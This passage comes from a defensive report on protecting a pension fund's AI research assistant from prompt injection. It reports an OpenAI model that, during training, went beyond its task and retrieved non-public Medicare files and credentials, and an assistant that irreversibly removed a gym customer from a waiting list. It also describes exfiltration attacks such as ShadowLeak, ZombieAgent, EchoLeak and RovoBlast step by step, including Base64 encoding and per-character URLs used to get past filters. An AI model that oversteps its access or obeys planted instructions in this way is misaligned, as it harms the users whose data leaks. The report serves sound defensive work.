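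Administrators can automate part of the last step. According to PromptArmor, ChatGPT lets them choose whether to enable all the actions a connector adds later, only those that read data, or none. The fund should choose none, but it still needs the hash because a publisher can rewrite an approved tool's description without adding an action.

Reviewing changes should be manageable with a small number of connectors. If 37% of connectors change in six weeks, a fund with two average ones can expect to review a change about every eight weeks, or more often if the same connector keeps changing. An organisation with 50 would have to re-review 18 or 19 in six weeks. Its reviewers might start approving changes without reading them, so the software should show exactly which lines differ.

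A matching hash proves only that the published text is the same. The supplier could start keeping a copy of every file that passes through its server without changing the hash. The fund has to rely on its contract to prevent that, and on narrow scopes to limit how many files the server can reach.

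## What should the assistant be permitted to do?

Once the fund has reviewed its connectors, it has to decide which of their tools the assistant may use, for which tasks, and when a person must agree first. Those decisions are easier if the fund sorts the tools by effect:

- **Read public:** fetch something anyone can see, such as a regulatory filing.
- **Read private:** search the mailbox or the document store.
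- **Write reversibly:** make a change the fund can undo, such as saving a draft.
- **Write irreversibly:** make a change it can't undo, such as permanently deleting a file.
- **Communicate outward:** pass data to someone outside the fund.

Many tools belong to more than one class. Sending an email communicates outward and is also irreversible. Editing a shared file is reversible, but it also communicates outward if a broker can open the file. The fund should apply to each tool the rules for its most dangerous class.

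Whether a change is reversible can depend on who runs the system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

### Why "read-only" is not harmless

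A tool that only reads the web is still an outward channel, because the model can write private data into the address it opens.

An assistant can leak data through its choice of which link to open, even if it never writes an address itself. Suppose a promoter's page has 100 links, numbered 00 to 99, and hidden text instructs the assistant to open the one that matches a manager's quoted fee. For a quote of 0.85%, the assistant opens link 85, and the promoter can read the fee from the server's log.

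A read request can also change something. Opening some email links immediately confirms or cancels a subscription, and a badly secured site may carry out commands in a request. "Read-only" is a more meaningful limit on the document store, where requests go to a supplier the fund has already reviewed.

### Permissions for a task

A connector's permissions usually belong to an account, so they stay the same for every task until somebody revokes them. Under least privilege per task, the assistant would get access to only one manager's messages for the fee comparison, and only until the note is finished.

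In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) advise organisations to limit access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and withdraw extra rights as soon as a subtask ends. They also recommend checking every request centrally, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at start-up.

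The agencies illustrate the risk with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and never reviews that access. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

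The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. If the model could widen its access whenever a task seemed to need it, planted text could prompt it to do so. The orchestrator should therefore set the permissions when the analyst chooses the task, before the model has read anything from outside. That is practical for a recurring task like the fee comparison. The access needed for open-ended research is harder to predict, so the assistant has to start with narrow access that the analyst can extend.

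Narrow scopes limit what an injected instruction can reach, but short-lived tokens don't stop one that takes effect while the token is valid. Spending and rate limits prevent large bills and slow down bulk copying, but they do little against small leaks. Suppose the orchestrator allows 60 web requests per task, with up to 200 characters of free text in each. One task could then send out 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words, which could be most of an investment memo, and a fee quote would fit into a single request.

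### Separate sessions for the web and for private documents

The fund can stop these small leaks by dividing the work into two sessions. The web session can search and open pages but can't see the mailbox or the document store. When it finishes, the orchestrator passes the web session's notes to a private session, which can read the mailbox and the document store but can't reach the web or send anything back to the web session.

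The fee comparison still works if the assistant collects the published fees first, then finds last spring's quote and writes the note. If the manager's PDF contains hidden instructions to put rivals' quotes into a web address, the assistant can't open that address because the private session has no tool for doing so.

The orchestrator's memory could undermine this separation by carrying a note from a private session into a later web session, so each kind of session needs its own memory. The analyst can also undermine it by typing a confidential figure into the web session.

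The fund's permission table might look like this:

| Tool | Effect | Web session | Private session | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Reads public data, communicates outward | Yes | No | 60 requests per task, shared with opening pages |
| Open a web page | Reads public data, communicates outward | Yes | No | No passwords, logins or forms |
| Search the mailbox | Reads private data | No | Yes | Correspondents the analyst has named |
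| Search the document store | Reads private data | No | Yes | Infrastructure folder only |
| Save a draft note or email | Writes reversibly | No | Yes | New drafts only, with no overwriting |
| Send an email | Communicates outward, irreversible | No | With approval | One message per approval |
| Delete or share a file | Writes irreversibly or communicates outward | No | No | The access token lacks the scope |

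If the report viewer also blocks remote links and images, the private session can send data out only by email. That leaves 6 (3 × 2 × 1) of the 18 leak paths counted earlier, and all 6 require the analyst to approve the email. The web session adds no leak paths because it has no private store.

The drawback is that the assistant can't look up something it has just found in the mailbox. The analyst has to start a new web session and type the question, and so decides what to reveal.

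### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for such designs. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, since C includes changing or deleting things as well as sending data out. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, it can start on the web and then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems, which is the order the fund uses.

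The mailbox supplies both A and B, so any session that reads it has already used its two properties. Applied to the analyst's work, the rule gives these results:

| Task | Properties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise public news about infrastructure funds | A and C | Runs alone |
| Compare published fees with last spring's quote | A and C, then A and B | Runs alone if the web research comes first |
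| Research a company named in a confidential memo | A, B and C | The analyst writes or approves the query |
| Answer a manager's email using the fund's memos | A, B and C | The analyst approves the email |
| Email colleagues a weekly digest of the fund's own memos | B and C | Runs alone if the orchestrator excludes outsiders' files |

The fund's permission table is stricter than the rule in the last case, because it requires approval for every email. Even without an attack, an assistant can expose a memo by picking the wrong recipient.

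That case illustrates a wider objection to the rule, that two properties can be enough to do damage. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". But an assistant with A and B can still write a false comparison that leads to a bad investment, and one with A and C can submit a form in the fund's name by following instructions on a web page.

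A defender of the rule could reply that any system worth damaging is "sensitive", so an agent that can change it also has B. This reply works only if the team recognises every sensitive system in advance. Meta also claims less in its text than in its diagram. It says only that following the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and it lists agent mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation among the problems that remain.

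### Overreach without an attacker

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had told it to break in. The model was working on an ordinary research task during internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI expected its models to answer such questions from published statistics.

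Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorised actions. It ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records.

The first reports of such an incident can be incomplete. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 10 September notice to the Australian government, which reported no evidence of access to credentials. Later that month, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things.

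We can't tell from one experimental model how often a commercial assistant would do this. But the Medicare case was not isolated. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so such behaviour may still be rare.

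The case is also difficult for the Rule of Two. Judging by the published accounts, the model was set up to read the web (A) and send requests (C), and it obtained B by its own actions. An injection detector would have found nothing either, since no planted text was involved.

Limits on an assistant therefore have to hold even when the model tries to get around them, so software outside the model must enforce them. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes one such tool, nono, which uses the core of the operating system to block an agent's access to sensitive files in a way the model cannot override. OpenAI responded to the Medicare incident with more network restrictions and monitoring. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model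 in training uses the internet in an unintended way.

For the pension fund, a list of permitted websites would not be enough, because the Medicare portal was a legitimate source of public statistics. The gateway between the assistant and the web also has to restrict what the assistant can send. It could allow published pages and files but refuse requests the model composes for a site's underlying data service. The analyst would then have to collect some statistics by hand.

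The orchestrator should also stop and alert the analyst when a site refuses access. Before the Medicare model turned to the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Stopping then would have alerted a person before the breach.

### What people can usefully approve

The Five Eyes agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agents are a weak check on each other when they read the same poisoned document, since it may mislead all of them.

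Before the assistant sends an email, the approval screen should show the analyst the recipient's full address, the complete text, every attachment and the private sources the session has read. The orchestrator has to build this screen from the actual tool call. If the model wrote it instead, an attacker who controlled the model could make a leaked contract look like a meeting request. The approval should cover only that exact message, so any later change requires new approval.

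People also approve things out of habit, as NIST warns, and Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way its rule can fail. Meta gives no figures, so the fund can't tell from this how many bad requests its own analysts would approve. The fund could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with an obviously wrong recipient and counting how often analysts approve it.

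Approval works best for actions that are rare, easy to understand and impossible to undo, such as emailing a contract to an unknown address. A web search can't be undone either, since the search company has already received the query, but it is neither rare nor easy to understand. If one task involves 60 web requests and the analyst spends ten seconds on each, approving them takes ten minutes, and even a careful analyst would see nothing odd about opening link 85. The agencies list outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need approval, but for a research assistant that would include every search. Separate sessions protect the fund better against the risks of web searches. The analyst can check reversible changes, such as a saved draft, afterwards.

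### Low-risk tasks only

Beyond limiting privileges, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

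Taken literally, this advice rules out the fee comparison, which depends on a confidential quote. The fund could follow the advice by using only the web session and having the analyst add the quote by hand, which takes a few minutes for a single figure. The case for connecting the private stores is stronger when the analyst needs to compare dozens of old quotes, but doing so departs from the guidance, and the fund should record who accepted the risk.

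If the fund does go ahead, the agencies' advice to deploy gradually still applies. The fund could begin with public research, then add one folder of the document store, and connect the mailbox last, withdrawing access if tests fail. It needs the limits on web requests from the first day, because the task that led to the Medicare breach was also a search for public statistics.

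## Can the design stop untrusted text from causing harmful actions?

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked assistant can do, but the model still chooses what to do within those limits. Several research groups have tried to build assistants in which planted text can't cause a harmful action even if the model obeys it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger an action with harmful side effects once a model has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant built on current models can guarantee this, so all their designs give up some abilities to achieve it.

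### The reference monitor

The underlying idea is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and data and decides whether each access may go ahead. It has to meet three requirements:

- Every access goes through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

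In a research assistant, the monitor belongs in the orchestrator, where it allows or refuses each tool call the model writes. If the report viewer fetched images without going through the orchestrator, those requests would bypass the monitor. If the model could edit its own permissions file, planted text could lead the model to change what the monitor allows. A second language model would make a poor monitor, because nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible input.

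Dehghantanha lists the parts of an assistant whose compromise would undermine its security. They include the software that runs tools, the store of credentials, the index of private documents and the model's weights. The weights are far too large to verify in this way, so the designs below try to keep the system secure even when a model that reads outside text has been hijacked.

### Six design patterns

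Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. Here is what a fund manager's poisoned PDF could still do under each of them.

| Pattern | How it works | What the poisoned PDF could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the model can't use the PDF either |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything from outside | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
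| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as a number | Misstate the manager's own fee |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the documents | Corrupt the text the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt values inside the program |
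| Context minimisation | The orchestrator removes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's request | Much the same as before, since this pattern mainly targets hostile text in the request itself |

Map-reduce suits a comparison of thirty managers' fees. The orchestrator gives each PDF to its own isolated model, and ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't a percentage. A manager could use hidden text to make the model report a false fee, but could do the same by printing a false fee in the PDF.

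Fixing the plan in advance gives only partial protection. If the analyst asks the assistant to email today's schedule to a colleague, text planted in a calendar invitation can't add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. Even a short list of harmless-looking tools can be enough for an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose plan allows it only to find and move files. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

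The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps all outside text away from the planning model. A second, quarantined model reads each document, and the orchestrator stores its answer under a name such as "fee_1". The planning model sees only the name and can pass it to a tool, and the orchestrator fills in the value when it runs the call. The quarantined model can still do harm if it receives a secret and an attacker's text together. For example, if it uses the fund's memos to draft a reply to an outsider's email, instructions hidden in the email could make it encode part of a memo in the reply using invisible characters.

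### CaMeL: the request as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues, who also built AgentDojo, developed the code-then-execute pattern in a system called CaMeL (2025). The planning model turns the user's request into a program before anything from outside arrives. For the fee comparison, the program might look like this:

```
mail = search_mail("fee quote, last spring")
old_fee = ask_quarantined_model("Which fee does this quote?", mail)
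page = open_page(address_from_analyst)
new_fee = ask_quarantined_model("Which fee does this list?", page)
send_email("investment committee", compare(old_fee, new_fee))
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and tracks where each value came from. Text on the web page can't add a line, because the program was complete before the page opened. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the origins of the recipient and the message against the fund's policy. The recipient came from the analyst's request, so the policy could allow the email. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the web page, the policy could refuse the email.

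*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the network and files. A sandbox that permits outgoing email also permits a plausible email written by an attacker, while CaMeL can refuse the email because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL for using a subset of Python. Python programs can change the type of a variable while running, jump elsewhere after an error and inspect themselves, which makes it hard to prove in advance where their data will go. The paper suggests a purpose-built language that would let software enforce the rules before the program starts.

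### FIDES: labels on data

A CaMeL program can't be replanned in response to what it reads. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, allows some replanning. Information-flow control means labelling data by origin and secrecy, and using the labels to allow or refuse actions. FIDES works in four steps:

1. A tool returns a result, and the orchestrator labels each part of it as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.
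2. If a part has a stricter label than the conversation so far, the orchestrator stores it as a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Once it opens the variable, the stricter label applies to the whole conversation.
4. Before each tool call, the orchestrator checks the labels against the policy.

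The quarantined model's answer can be as narrow as yes or no. Suppose the assistant should create a calendar entry if a recent email contains a meeting request. The planning model receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and names into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The first answer comes from an untrusted email, but a policy can accept it because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction.

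### An allowed email and a refused one

Suppose a broker sends the analyst an email containing hidden instructions for any assistant to forward the fund's investment memo to a new address. Each piece of data has a label that shows whether it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and lists the people who may read it. The email has the label (U, {analyst, broker}), and the memo has the label (T, {analyst, colleague}).

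When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i = U if i₁ or i₂ is U, and otherwise i = T

A summary of the email and the memo is therefore untrusted and private to the analyst: (U, {analyst}). For a request made in conversation c to send data d to recipients A, the rule is:

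allow send(A, d) if and only if i(c) = T or A ⊆ R(d)

The assistant may send data if no untrusted text has entered the conversation, or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data.

| Request | Conversation | Who may read the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the memo to the new address after opening the broker's email | Untrusted | Analyst, colleague | Refused |
| Send the memo to the colleague after opening the broker's email | Untrusted | Analyst, colleague | Allowed |
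| Send the colleague a summary of both | Untrusted | Analyst | Refused |
| Send the memo to a new address at the analyst's request, before opening the email | Trusted | Analyst, colleague | Allowed |

The outcome doesn't depend on whether the model detected the attack. But the refused summary may be harmless, so the orchestrator should ask the analyst about it instead of abandoning the task.

The rule limits where data goes, but an attacker can still influence which permitted emails the assistant sends. For instance, the broker's hidden text could make it send the colleague an old memo when it would be misleading. A stricter policy would require both conditions, but the assistant could then send no email after opening an outsider's message.

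### Results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Averaged equally over the benchmark's four settings, their results were:

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES with policy checks off | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary assistant with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks on | 0 | 50% |

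Hiding untrusted text stopped most attacks, but only the policy checks stopped all of them. The paper's headline 8% gain for FIDES is relative to the ordinary assistant under the same checks. FIDES scored about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected assistant. GPT-4o's mistakes with variables caused some of that loss, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did better.

The result of zero successful attacks also needs qualification. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but the pension fund won't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. They also discounted three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful against FIDES. The kinds of case they discounted include messages that the policy allowed and attacks that changed a text without affecting the plan.

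Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to designs with policy checks. In practice, products without them often ask the user to approve every consequential action, but studies count the unprotected assistant's tasks as if those approvals cost nothing. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the tasks each design completed without any approval. They also built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA, in which the planning model knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo were:

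| Design | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary assistant with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

Labels reduced the number of approvals the user had to give. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

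PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by asking the user to endorse a document once. The assistant then treats the document as trusted, so an email listing ten jobs requires one decision instead of ten. This is risky when the document contains hidden text. An analyst who endorsed the manager's PDF would also endorse the instructions in pale type. Kolluri and colleagues assume people catch every attack they are asked about and leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

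They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a set of browser tasks on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab. Attacks diverted the ordinary assistant in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and took about as many steps as the ordinary assistant. But the only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, did not require the assistant to read what other people had written, which a research assistant has to do.

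### What the guarantee depends on

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) uses Isabelle/HOL, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. It compares an assistant with a hypothetical twin that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. The assistant is secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two secrets that they couldn't tell apart using the twin. This definition allows intended disclosures, such as a calendar assistant telling anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free.

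The main theorem concerns a "fence", which withdraws tools from the assistant. If, when the assistant first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could make it call, the assistant meets this standard whatever its plan. Withdrawing the tools later can be unsafe. If the assistant reads an outsider's email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool, the planted text could make it send out the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads isn't safe either, because the assistant's memory may already hold private data from an earlier session.

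Dongol also gives a reason for the fund's rule that each approval covers one exact message. If the analyst's approval covers whatever email comes next, planted text can cause the assistant to use it to send a secret, and the monitor then blocks the email the analyst wanted. Approving the exact text prevents this. But an attacker who can observe when the assistant sends emails may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text, because the email goes out one step earlier if they match.

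The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and that neither a secret nor the monitor's earlier decisions affect when the model follows the instruction. It also excludes a search engine run by the attacker, who could tailor the results to a query containing private data. Displaying a reply must not load an outside image, and a new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted text. A monitor that refused every call would pass Dongol's test, so the fund has to measure usefulness separately.

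A proof doesn't make the fund's labels correct. If an administrator marked the whole document store as trusted because it is internal, the manager's PDF would be trusted too. The assistant could follow the hidden instructions in it, and every check would pass. Someone at the fund has to decide how to label each source and who may read it, and review those decisions when the sources change.

FIDES also doesn't prevent leaks through the assistant's choice of actions. If a plan opens a manager's web page only when last spring's quote was above 1%, the page's owner can learn something about the quote from the visit, even though the address contains no private data. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a rule strict enough to prevent them would block most useful work.

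None of these designs checks whether an answer is true. A poisoned email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary or the wrong fee, and the orchestrator will still send that result, though only to permitted readers. Requiring trusted sources for every value would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer use the open web.

### When the plan depends on the reading

Luo and colleagues object that a research assistant is useful because it changes its plan as it reads. If the analyst asks why a manager raised its fees, the best next search depends on the page the assistant just opened. They conclude that designs with a fixed plan can protect actions such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research. Dongol's proofs don't cover assistants whose model chooses every tool call, because without a fixed plan there is no twin to compare them with.

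Results on AgentDojo give some idea of how much such a design reduces task completion, although Luo and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes no long research tasks or reports. Costa and colleagues sorted its tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the assistant finds. It does in 5% of the office tasks, and FIDES with GPT-4o completed 59% of all office tasks, against 75% for the unprotected assistant. It does in 44% of the banking tasks, where completion fell from 99% to 53%. Many of these require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Travel tasks don't fit the pattern, since only 10% of them depend on what the assistant finds but completion still fell from 70% to 41%. FIDES completed 68% of them with o1, so GPT-4o accounted for much of that loss.

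Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would reply that many tasks don't need a new plan. They think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted text, as long as the plan can handle details such as an unknown number of recipients. The fee comparison is similar because the analyst knows at the start which two figures to look up. FIDES's narrow answers also allow some flexibility, since a quarantined model could choose from a list of next steps, such as opening the latest accounts or looking for an older fee schedule.

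The fund's separate web session can also plan freely because it has nothing private to leak, although planted pages can still misdirect it. Luo and colleagues report that a method for keeping follow-up queries close to the original question cut the rate at which planted documents infected the research from 38.5% to 18.3%. However, that test covered only ten questions, and a similar method did nothing against their own invented measures of quality.

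Even with these designs, research on a company named in a confidential memo remains difficult and still needs the analyst's approval under the Rule of Two. A fixed plan would miss promising leads, and the label rule would stop the assistant from sending the company's name to a search engine after opening an outside page.

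## How does private data leave, and how should output be handled?

Labels and fixed plans can refuse only the flows that pass through the orchestrator, so the fund needs to know every route by which data could get out. The three outward channels counted earlier break down into a longer list:

| Channel | How the data gets out | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries, including queries to connectors | The model includes private facts in the words it searches for | The search company or the connector's supplier |
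| Opened web addresses | The model adds private text to an address, or conveys it by its choice of address | The site's owner, in the server's log |
| Automatically loaded images | The browser requests the image's address as soon as it displays the report | The owner of the image server |
| Clickable links | The same request goes out when the analyst clicks | The owner of the linked site |
| Sent email | The message or an attachment contains the data | The recipient |
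| Shared records | The assistant writes private text into a calendar event, ticket, log or shared document | Everyone who can open the record |
| Files | An exported document contains the data, or a remote image or formula that sends it out when someone opens the file | The recipient, or the owner of the remote server |
| Permitted services that accept uploads | The assistant uploads data to an approved service, but into an attacker's account | The account holder |

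A link can leak private data without a click if the report arrives through a chat app. PromptArmor points out that apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links in a message, which sends the same request as a click.

The last row describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that works with a user's files. By default, Cowork can send web traffic only to a short list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's developer API. Willison (2026) describes how PromptArmor put an attacker's Anthropic API key in the planted instructions. Cowork then uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through the permitted API domain.

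### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025, the security company Radware twice got ChatGPT to send out private email by opening URLs. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the first attack, which targeted Deep Research with a Gmail connector. The attacker sends the user an email with instructions in tiny or white text. When the user later asks for research on the day's messages, the agent reads the attacker's email, finds an employee's name and home address in another message, and opens a URL containing those details on the attacker's server.

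In Radware's early attempts, the agent refused plain requests to send data out, and it searched for the attacker's address instead of opening it. Radware then named the page-opening tool in the email and told the agent to keep trying if a request failed. It also had the agent convert the details into Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that nobody can read at a glance. The model encoded the details before it called the tool, so the software checking the call received only the string.

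Radware says the final version of its prompt-injection email worked every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email that Radware published and gives a success rate of 50%. The two rates may not describe the same test, because Radware used several variants and neither company says how many attempts its figure is based on.

The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so blocking images in the report would not have stopped it, and the employer's web gateway had no traffic to inspect. The Record quotes the researchers as saying that business customers would find such attacks nearly impossible to detect, because the only log of the request is on the provider's side.

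Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, after the fix ChatGPT would open a URL only exactly as it had received it, without adding anything to it.

On 26 September, Radware reported an attack that did not require ChatGPT to add anything to a web address. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space, and ChatGPT spelled out the private text by opening the matching addresses one after another. Because requests can arrive out of order, Radware also used a separate set of 36 addresses (26 letters and 10 digits) for each position in the text. OpenAI fixed this flaw on 16 December.

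The August fix blocked one way of using the channel but left the channel open. If the pension fund's assistant couldn't alter addresses and each address stood for a single character, its limit of 60 web requests per task would cap a leak at 60 characters instead of 12,000. That would be too few for a whole investment memo but enough for a fee quote, which needs only three or four.

Radware found a similar gap in the protection of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connector in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. A shared file could therefore plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read and obey the attacker's email before answering each new message.

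OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter check. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public web addresses. ChatGPT may open an address automatically if that exact address is in the index, because an address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain the user's data. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to try another site or the user gets a warning.

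An agent that can visit only indexed addresses can still leak data through which ones it visits. Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands of pages for a larger vocabulary. He suggests not letting the agent visit the same address twice in a session. This would stop an attack that uses one page per character, since almost any sentence repeats a letter. But Radware's version uses a separate set of addresses for each position in the message, so it never repeats an address. An attacker would need 720 indexed pages to send any 20 letters and digits this way, 36 for each position, so Rehberger's idea makes the attack harder to set up but doesn't prevent it.

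### Leaks from Copilot, Gemini and Rovo

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker get past three safeguards (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The attacker's email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through. Copilot's output filter removed Markdown links only if the address was right beside the linked words, so the attacker used Markdown's other form, which lists the addresses separately. The page that displayed Copilot's answer could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. That service passed the request, with the private data in it, to the attacker's server.

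Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known attack tool to take data from a production system through prompt injection. That claim seems too strong, because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak outside research, and Rehberger had reported the same kind of leak through images in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023.

In the Gemini case, private data could leak through a calendar event without going to an outside server. The Hacker News reports that the security company Miggo hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about the day's meetings, Gemini gave a harmless answer but also created a new event summarising the user's private meetings. In many companies' calendars, the sender of the invitation could read that event. Google had already changed Gemini after an earlier attack through calendar invitations, according to Android Authority.

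In August 2026, PromptArmor and Varonis published separate findings about Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for searching Jira tickets and Confluence documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the attacker's instructions are in a file that the user uploads, while in Varonis' *RovoBlast* they are in a link that opens Rovo with the text already in the chat box.

| Case | Entry point | Private data | Channel | Fix |
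|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | An outsider's email | Email and files the user can open | An image address, fetched through a Teams service | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 |
| Calendar flaw (Gemini) | The description of an invitation | Details of private meetings | A new event the attacker could often read | Google added protections after Miggo's report |
| PromptArmor's finding (Rovo) | An uploaded file | Tickets, documents and data from connectors | An address that Rovo opens | None at publication, over two months after the report to Atlassian |
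| RovoBlast (Rovo) | A link that fills in the chat box | Tickets, documents and data from connected services | Rovo's built-in web research agent | Atlassian fixed it |

PromptArmor's attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens pages. The pension fund should therefore test each setting like this by asking the assistant to open an address on a server the fund controls and checking whether a request arrives.

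RovoBlast also shows a weakness in labelling data by origin. The attacker's text arrives in the field for the user's own request, so an orchestrator would normally label it as trusted. The orchestrator therefore has to treat text from a link as untrusted until the user has read it and chosen to send it. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, notes that Rovo neither asked for confirmation nor marked the session as started from a link.

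In June, a year after EchoLeak, Varonis (2026) disclosed SearchLeak, another attack on Copilot. It could take email and files from Copilot's Enterprise Search after one click on a link. The attack combined a prompt in the link with two ordinary web faults. One let the attacker insert HTML into the page during a brief gap in its processing, and the other let the attacker make a trusted server fetch an address. Copilot had no internet access in this case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft has since dealt with the flaw on its own servers.

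### What search queries reveal

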